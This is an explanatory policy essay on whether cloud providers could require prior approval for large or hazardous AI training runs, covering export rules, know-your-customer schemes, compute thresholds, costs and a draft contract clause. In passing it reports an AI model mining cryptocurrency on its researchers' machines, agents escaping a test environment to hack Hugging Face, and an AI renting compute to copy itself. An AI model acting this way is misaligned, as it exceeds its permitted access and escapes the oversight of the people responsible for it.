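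This comes closest to a legal ban on a particular kind of training run. It works like a prior-approval rule, except that the government gives the approval. It has no minimum size, so it could cover the small protein model if the provider knew that a customer in an embargoed country wanted it for biological weapons. It would not cover an American company that trained the same model for itself, though other weapons laws might.

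The statement is guidance rather than a regulation, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out. In it, BIS explained how it reads existing export regulations, and violations of those can bring civil or criminal penalties. BIS can also put a foreign company that has broken no rule on its Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American goods. For a cloud provider that depends on American chips, this could be as serious as a fine.

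### Renting chips to Chinese companies

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence for advanced chips when the parties know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company based in an embargoed country or Macau. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The provider does not need to know anything about military use for the rule to apply. BIS decides applications case by case.

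A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). TPP is an export-control measure of speed:

TPP of a chip = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

For the H100 in the previous section, this is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 34% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and need over 12 years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore affects Chinese customers far smaller than the leading AI developers, but the protein model's 115 H100s would be well below the threshold.

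A provider can apply this threshold by counting chips, without working out how long a job will last or whether the customer is training a model or using a finished one, because the rule covers both uses. In this respect the threshold is more like a cloud quota than a mining ban.

The rule exempts one kind of workload from its licence requirement: "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, because BIS considers them less of a threat. A data centre that rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese shopping company would therefore have to know whether the company is using the chips to recommend products or to train a language model. A company training a language model would have an obvious reason to claim it was recommending products.

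The rule also requires a data centre to get a licence if it starts supplying a significant volume to Chinese companies after it has bought its chips. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In practice, a data centre that doesn't get a licence has to turn these customers away or supply them with less.

BIS has tried to close some of the gaps that helped miners avoid limits. Data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, which should make it harder to use a shell company in Singapore. They must also identify their end users if they serve companies in places such as China, Russia or Iran (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*). Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator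 can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several linked buildings. But a customer who rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies might still avoid the threshold.

American data centres appear to be largely outside the rule, which applies when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. A company in Virginia that buys its chips in the United States does none of these, so it can probably still rent them to a Chinese customer unless the May 2025 test applies. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old freedom to rent out computing but does not end it.

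The details could change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing across data centres. It also thinks some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

In the same document, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and which was never enforced. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some models' weights. Now that the rule and Executive Order 14110 are gone, whether US export law requires a provider to refuse a customer depends heavily on where that customer comes from.

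The United States even requires some Chinese companies to identify their users. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, American companies can sell certain chips to China only if, among other conditions, the buyer uses rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. American officials would presumably find these checks hard to verify.

### What Congress and others have proposed

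The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled chips over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. As late as mid-November, Tang reported only that the bill had passed the House.

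The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access where the Commerce Secretary finds it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, but would not itself order any provider to refuse a customer. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval. The bill has no compute threshold and does not mention training, so the department could choose a narrow rule or a very broad one.

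It would mainly affect chips in the United States. The definition of remote access has no exception for them, so the department could require the company in Virginia to get a licence for its Chinese customer. But the power would cover only foreign users, so an American developer could still start a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP without anyone's approval.

Two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That might help a provider that wants to report a customer but worries about breaking its confidentiality promises, though a provider that preferred to keep the customer would not have to report anything.

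The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would go much further than either bill by pausing advanced AI development, but it isn't law.

Scher and colleagues (2025) have drafted an international agreement that would limit AI training no matter who does it. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, governments would monitor training above certain compute thresholds and restrict or prohibit it, while inference would remain legal. Of all these proposals, this one is closest to the mining ban because it excludes a kind of computation rather than a kind of customer. It also depends much more than the November 2026 rule does on distinguishing training from inference, which reinforcement learning has made harder. The agreement is a proposal by researchers and doesn't bind any government or provider.

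### The case for know-your-customer rules

Egan and Heim argued for legal duties on cloud providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), before most of these rules existed. At the time, American providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Banks have long had to check their clients' identities, and Microsoft had already suggested applying the idea to AI.

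Their scheme would apply above a threshold in total operations, which the Commerce Department would revise as training became more efficient. Above the threshold, a provider would verify the customer's identity, look for signs of fraud and keep records. It would also report customers who matched the government's high-risk profiles, and the government could then order it to deny them access. The scheme therefore combines all three duties without requiring a provider to judge by itself whether a model was dangerous.

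Their main argument is that rented chips are easier to control than sold ones, because a cloud provider can cut a customer off at any time. An exporting country can't take back a chip once it has gone abroad, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to American clouds. They feared it would cost American companies business and push China to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere, and that American officials would then see less of what Chinese developers were doing. The November 2026 rule partly follows this reasoning, since it has a threshold and allows licences.

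The argument is strongest while a model is still in training. Cutting off a customer after a month stops the remaining work, but the provider can't recover a finished model that the customer has already copied elsewhere. The provider would have to act early, probably on incomplete information.

Within the United States, the scheme could also warn the government of sudden advances and show which companies were training the largest models. If Congress later required a licence for such training, providers could check for one before supplying the machines. Egan and Heim also consider an AI system that tries to rent computing in order to copy itself, and suggest checking that every large customer is a genuine legal entity. That check might stop an AI agent from opening its own account, but it would not have stopped Alibaba's ROME model from mining, because ROME used machines its researchers had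 already reserved.

A know-your-customer rule would miss developers that own their data centres, because they don't rent computing from a provider. Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme might eventually cover in-house computing above the threshold, with these companies monitoring themselves and keeping records. Self-monitoring would be much weaker than a check by a separate provider, which has less to gain from the training run.

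Providers would also need to cooperate to catch customers who split their work across several providers. Competitors who exchange information about customers may break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what providers may share.

### Constitutional objections

Egan and Heim argue that controls based on compute usage need not reduce privacy, because providers already have the usage data. Lu largely accepts this for objective measurements, such as how much processing power a customer used and how long a training run lasted. The US Constitution is a more serious obstacle if the government wants to know what is in the training data or what the model can do.

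The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not normally stop a company from looking for misuse of its own services. Lu argues, however, that a provider may count as the government's agent if it has no independent purpose for monitoring its customers. Providers have an obvious reason to look for miners, who often cost them money. They have much less reason to investigate whether a paying customer's protein model is dangerous, so a legally required search would be easier to challenge.

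The government could reply that customers have already given their data to the provider. Under the third-party doctrine, American courts have often held that people can't expect full privacy for information they hand to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu thinks this argument works for usage figures but not for encrypted content. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their own encryption keys, so they can store data with Microsoft without revealing it to the company.

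Providers might try to solve the problem by writing consent into their terms of service. Lu argues that whether this worked would depend on how specific and clear the terms were. A clause as short as the mining ban would probably not be enough, because a customer who agrees not to do something has not clearly agreed to let the government read their files to check.

The other objection comes from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Lu thinks routine reports of compute use are likely to be lawful but sees more difficulty with subjective or burdensome ones. A provider that has to report a model as potentially malicious is giving an opinion it may not hold, rather than a measurement such as 10²⁶ FLOP. The January 2024 draft could have required such opinions.

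Lu also argues that a law requiring providers to write software that decrypts customers' data would probably be compelled speech, because code is a form of expression. This seems less persuasive than the privacy argument, because code also makes machines work, and governments often require companies to build particular features into their products. A court might treat a decryption tool as another such feature, even if it found the resulting search unconstitutional.

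Reporting measurements can do harm even when no content is reported. If competitors saw a report that a company had rented 40,000 chips for three months, they could estimate when to expect its new model, so the government would have to keep such reports confidential. Still, collecting these reports is much less intrusive than reading a hospital's patient records to find out what the hospital is training.

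A rule based on size could therefore work with information the government can probably require, but a rule against particular hazardous models would have to rely on developers' own declarations or on the kind of access to content that Lu considers open to challenge.

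## Would a rule modelled on the mining ban work for AI?

A rule modelled on the mining ban could make large AI training runs wait for somebody's approval, but only if the big providers were willing to enforce it against some of their best customers. It would do much less about small hazardous models. The mining ban is practical because providers can easily identify miners and lose little revenue by refusing them. Large training runs are also fairly easy to identify, but refusing them would cost providers a great deal of revenue. Providers would lose little by refusing work on small hazardous models, but they would have trouble identifying it.

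### The case for it

Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as "highly feasible", since providers control the hardware and already do this. They also point out that governments rely on other companies in a similar way, such as airlines, which have to verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding for specified violations. A compute provider wouldn't need to understand a model to ask for a document, just as an airline doesn't need to work out for itself whether a passenger is dangerous.

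Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could put safety conditions in their own terms, or that a regulation could make them withhold computing from unapproved runs. The mining ban is a precedent only for the first approach. But a provider could combine the two by requiring in its own terms that somebody else approve large training runs. It could then refuse a run without having to judge the model.

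The scheme would affect few customers, and the provider wouldn't have to close every rule-breaker's account. Heim and colleagues mention milder steps, such as switching off a single workload, reducing the number of machines or charging a fine.

### Writing the clause

A provider could write such a clause quite easily. Google can change its standard terms with 30 days' notice, and cloud companies, unlike the utility in British Columbia, generally have no duty to serve everyone.

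Some cloud contracts already set conditions on AI use. Sinnet's terms for the AWS region in Beijing require customers who offer generative AI services in China to make official filings, and Google bans making deepfakes on Colab. Neither rule requires approval for large training runs. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote of providers "expanding" their terms to cover AI safety, so they evidently didn't regard such conditions as standard then.

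American states have so far left cloud providers out of their AI safety laws. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to have written procedures for customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, according to a summary on LegiPlex. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the two state laws that later passed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put duties only on developers. A provider that adopted an approval rule today would probably be acting voluntarily, and could drop it as easily as AWS and Microsoft dropped the approval route for miners.

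Competition law is a more serious difficulty. A cloud company that trains its own models would be deciding whether its rivals could train theirs. American and British regulators were already examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers when Heim and colleagues were writing. The researchers expected their proposals to have little effect on competition, because the rules would cover only a few providers and customers with very large workloads. That is not very reassuring, since those customers are the provider's rivals. A better answer is to have an outsider decide and apply the same standard to the provider's own models.

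The clause would also have to apply to customers with negotiated contracts. The provider could add it when a contract came up for renewal or when the customer asked for more machines. Until then, a customer with several years left on its contract could refuse it.

### Drawing the line

Mining is fairly clearly defined, despite borderline cases such as running a node. An AI rule would have to separate one kind of training from another, most obviously by size.

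The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this is better evidence than outsiders' estimates, which Kaplan says have typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes reinforcement learning. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released that year.

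The threshold also becomes less useful every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that AI training becomes about six times as efficient each year. If a result takes C operations now, then after t years it takes

C ÷ 6ᵗ.

Starting from 10²⁶ operations, with the same H100s, utilisation and 90-day run as in the earlier examples, this gives:

| Years from now | Operations for the same result | H100s needed |
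|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 38,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 180 |

If a provider kept its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, models as capable as the ones it meant to control would soon fall below it. If it lowered the threshold to keep covering those models, universities and ordinary companies would need approval within about three years.

The later rows probably exaggerate the problem, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. If the sixfold estimate mostly reflects gains at large scale, a small laboratory could not simply keep dividing by six.

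The threshold can also be used to decide which customers have to answer questions, even if it doesn't separate safe models from dangerous ones. Heim and colleagues expect new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, to appear first in models that take a lot of computing. At the sixfold rate, the computing needed for a given capability would take about 15 months to fall from 10²⁷ operations to a fixed threshold of 10²⁶. Governments and security teams could use that time to prepare. This argument is weaker if Kaplan's figures are typical of the industry, because some new capabilities would then first appear in models below the threshold.

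Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would deal with much of that. But David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed rule at that level because it could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷. This doesn't contradict Kaplan, who was describing most of one company's models, not the largest in the industry. The burden would depend on what developers have to do. A two-page declaration would be a trivial expense for somebody renting 3,800 H100s for three months, but a long safety review might not be.

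Somebody would have to revise the compute threshold regularly. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the state's technology department has to reassess the law's definitions every year, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. A provider could count the same way to stop customers from dividing one model's training into stages and counting each separately.

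The boundary between training and other work is also uncertain. Dean and Larsen (2026) faced a similar problem in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* when they designed a way for AI companies to report how much computing they use to make models more capable. They concede that this category is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't do much capability research under another label.

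This is a sensible test for a cloud contract too, but Dean and Larsen assume far better information than a provider has. In their scheme, the AI company logs the code and data behind each job, and an outside auditor checks the results. Even then, they think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. A company running 100,000 H100s at 34% utilisation performs about 10²⁷ operations a year. Six per cent of that is 6 × 10²⁵, enough for a hidden run well above the lower threshold.

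### What a refusal would cost

The mining analogy is weakest on money. Suppose an accelerator rents for $2.50 an hour, a round number chosen for illustration. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 38,000 H100s for 90 days would then bring in

38,000 × 2,160 hours × $2.50 ≈ $205 million.

That is more than twice the value, at September 2026 prices, of all the Monero that miners would produce worldwide in a year. The AI customer might also return the next year for a larger run. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a customer who was refused would probably take the money to a competitor rather than give up.

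A two-week review that left the 38,000 chips idle would also cost the provider about $32 million in lost rent. The provider could avoid most of this loss by starting the review when the customer first asked for the machines, since clusters of this size probably take months to arrange.

Some providers have a further reason to be lenient because they have ties to AI developers or train models themselves. In 2024 Heim and colleagues listed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's links with AWS and Google Cloud, and observed that the most advanced AI research was taking place at or with the largest cloud companies. A provider that owns part of a developer loses both rent and some of the value of its stake if it refuses the developer's workloads. A provider that trains its own models might treat rivals more strictly than itself.

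A provider might still adopt such a rule because it could be blamed, and perhaps sued, if a model trained on its machines did serious harm. Requiring approval may also be a small burden if nearly every applicant gets it, as was presumably the case for security tests on AWS. And some large developers want common rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the call for federal AI safety legislation that Sacks was responding to. But a developer that supports a law binding all its competitors might still resist a clause from one supplier, particularly one that sells a competing model.

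If all the main providers adopted the rule together, customers could not avoid it by switching between them, and no provider would lose business to the others. But an agreement among competitors about whom to serve could break antitrust law, so the government would probably have to approve or require it.

Lost revenue is much less of an obstacle to refusing small hazardous models. At the same assumed price, the small biology model described earlier would bring in about $207,000 for 30 days' use of 115 H100s. A large provider would hardly notice losing that customer, and would have good reason to fear the publicity if the model helped somebody make a weapon.

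### Who would approve, and on what grounds

AWS, Google and Microsoft never published their criteria for approving miners. This mattered little because few miners had a good reason to apply. Before applying, an AI company with $200 million to spend would want to know the criteria and how to appeal a refusal.

The provider is a poor judge of which AI workloads to approve. It may compete with the applicant or own part of it, and its staff know more about running data centres than about dangerous biology. A government agency would have more legitimacy, but the United States has no general federal licence for AI training that a developer could show to a provider. Developers covered by the EU's AI Act could at least show that they had notified the European Commission, though this would not prove that the Commission had approved the training.

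California is setting up a certification system that might fill the gap. Under a law signed in September 2026, the state will certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In November the governor's office recommended that the state also set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also be able to order a dangerous model to be shut down in an emergency. These proposals are not yet law, but a provider could accept a certificate from one of the new organisations without waiting for them to pass.

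The reviewer then needs a standard, and there are several candidates:

- *Expected harm.* A draft bill by Anthropic would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This addresses what people actually fear, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A high bar can also leave out serious events. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.
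- *Measured capability.* OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A provider also can't read the loss from its telemetry.
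- *Precautions.* The reviewer could check whether the developer has secured the model against theft, can shut it down and has arranged outside tests. These are all things a developer can show before it starts.

Checking precautions is the most practical basis for prior approval, but it is incomplete because a careful company can still train a model that is more dangerous than it expected. The reviewer could instead approve a run in stages. A developer might get permission for the first third of the computing, test the partly trained model and then ask to continue. The provider could enforce this by withholding machines until each stage is approved.

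### Whether refused customers would go elsewhere

After Hetzner cut off Solana's validators, most of them were running elsewhere within days. A company that needs 38,000 closely connected chips can't move as easily. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large system required chips in the same place, and that far fewer companies could supply them than there are banks. If the few providers with enough capacity all had the same rule, a developer they refused could wait a long time for a cluster.

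Rising efficiency would weaken such a rule by reducing the number of chips needed. Only a few providers may have 38,000 suitable chips to spare, but many more could supply 6,400. In the LessWrong discussion, one user worried that models made with under 10²⁶ operations would undermine any agreement that depends on monitoring large clusters. Another replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's most capable models took more than 10²⁶ operations. These are forum users' guesses, but a rule on large clusters can work only as long as the most worrying models need them.

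Like a know-your-customer rule, a voluntary rule would also not cover developers that own their data centres. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company shouldn't be able to escape oversight by describing its computing as internal, but only a law could prevent this, because a company using its own data centres has no cloud contract. Developers might also move to countries whose providers had no such rule, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential.

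### A draft clause

A clause that tried to deal with these problems might read:

1. *Customer will not train an AI model on the Services, or allow others to, without Provider's prior written approval if Customer intends the model's total training to exceed 10²⁵ operations on any machines, or if the model will learn mainly from the genetic or protein sequences of pathogens.*
2. *Training includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating data for the model.*
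3. *If Customer has enough capacity to perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, Customer will tell Provider what it mainly uses that capacity for, and will give notice before changing that use.*
4. *Provider will approve training if a reviewer on its published list certifies that the training meets Provider's published safety standard. Provider will hold its own models to the same standard.*

The word "intends" is necessary because a customer has used no operations on the first day of a run. SB 53 similarly covers a developer that has used "or intends to use" enough computing, according to the definitions quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The words "on any machines" stop customers, in principle, from dividing a run among providers and counting each part separately. The third item depends on capacity, which the provider can calculate from its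 own records, and would apply from about 3,800 H100s.

### A start-up seeking 20,000 accelerators

Suppose a new company asks for 20,000 H100s for 150 days to train a general language model. At 34% utilisation, the chips would perform about 8.7 × 10²⁵ operations. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not apply, but the draft clause would. The provider would know that the clause applied before providing any machines, because the company would have to request a higher quota anyway.

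The provider would check who owns the company, ask for the reviewer's certificate and withhold the machines until the certificate arrived. The rule is strongest in this case because the provider doesn't need a classifier, and refusing to start a job is much less disruptive than stopping one. Being new shouldn't exempt the company, so a cloud clause should not copy the revenue test in SB 53, which counts a developer as "large" only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with rich investors and nothing yet to sell would fall below that threshold.

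The provider would be tempted to make an exception, because the order is worth $180 million at the assumed price and the start-up could become a much bigger customer. The provider's sales staff would press hard for one if a competitor offered the same machines without the paperwork.

The start-up could also falsely claim to need the chips for a chatbot service, as Charles Parks falsely claimed to need them for an online school. A real chatbot's users would generate traffic, so a provider that saw almost none from outside would have good grounds to ask again.

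### A laboratory training a small pathogen model

If a laboratory rented 115 H100s for 30 days to train a model on virus genomes, the run would take 10²³ operations. That is a hundredth of the clause's general threshold, so only the clause's wording on pathogens would apply.

If the laboratory is developing vaccines and reads its contract, it will ask for approval. A prior-approval rule suits this case better than a flat ban, because the reviewer can approve the work on condition that the laboratory keeps the finished model secure. The reviewer would need to know virology, and an organisation certified to examine chatbots may not have that expertise. A small laboratory might also find the review expensive compared with its $207,000 bill.

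A laboratory with bad intentions would not apply for permission, and the provider could not tell from its telemetry that the work involved viruses. If the provider found out later, it could close the account for breach of contract, but probably too late to recover the model. The laboratory could also avoid the clause by buying about 15 servers with eight accelerators each.

The word "mainly" in the definition is also a problem, because it would exempt a general scientific model even if virus genomes made up a tenth of its training data. But if the word were removed, almost any large language model could need approval under the pathogen rule, since scientific papers and public databases contain some of these sequences.

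### A customer who switches from inference to training

The last customer already rents 10,000 H100s to run a popular chatbot and has declared this use. It later moves the chatbot to newer machines and starts training a model on the H100s. The training requires no new order and the bill for the H100s stays the same, so the provider's sales and billing staff have no reason to investigate. At 34% utilisation, the training would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 34 days.

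An honest customer would tell the provider and get approval first. If the customer said nothing, the provider would have about a month to detect the training from changes in telemetry and network traffic. Detection is plausible, since the best published classifier recognised nearly 99% of training in tests on small machines, but the provider would have to monitor continuously.

A provider that suspects a violation should first ask the customer to explain the workload. Google's usual method of suspending a whole project could take a chatbot with millions of users offline because of a mistaken flag. The provider could instead limit the suspicious machines while it waits for the customer's explanation. Heim and colleagues suggest something similar for workloads that raise warning signs.

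A gradual switch would be much harder to handle. Suppose the chatbot company saves its model's best answers and uses them to train the next one. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record whether each batch of inference feeds into training, and their illustrative report has a separate entry for customer traffic that is used for training. The draft clause covers "generating data for the model", but a provider can't tell what happens to an answer after the user has received it, so it would have to rely on the customer's records or an auditor.

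### Large runs

A prior-approval rule is workable for large rented runs. The threshold would be crude and need frequent revision, but tax and safety rules often rely on crude thresholds too. The rule still lacks a provider with enough reason to adopt it first and a trusted body to grant the approvals.

Providers could require customers to declare their use sooner than they could require them to obtain approval. A declaration rule would cost a provider very little, since it turns nobody away, and it would give the provider a baseline for noticing changes. But it would let every training run proceed, so it is closer to the reporting laws than to the mining ban. Providers would probably require approval only if they acted together or were under legal pressure, and the requirement wouldn't apply to developers with their own data centres until a law covered them.

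### Hazardous workloads

A provider could ban unapproved pathogen models now and lose almost no revenue. The ban would usefully prompt honest laboratories to come forward, but it would seldom stop the people it was meant for. It would help against them mainly by giving the provider a simple reason to act on a tip from the police or a former employee.

A rule about training also wouldn't cover the misuse of finished models. California's September order cites apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create biological weapons. Someone who asks a finished model for help doesn't need to train anything or rent an accelerator. Content checks like Bedrock's are likely to do more good against that kind of misuse than a ban on a class of workload.
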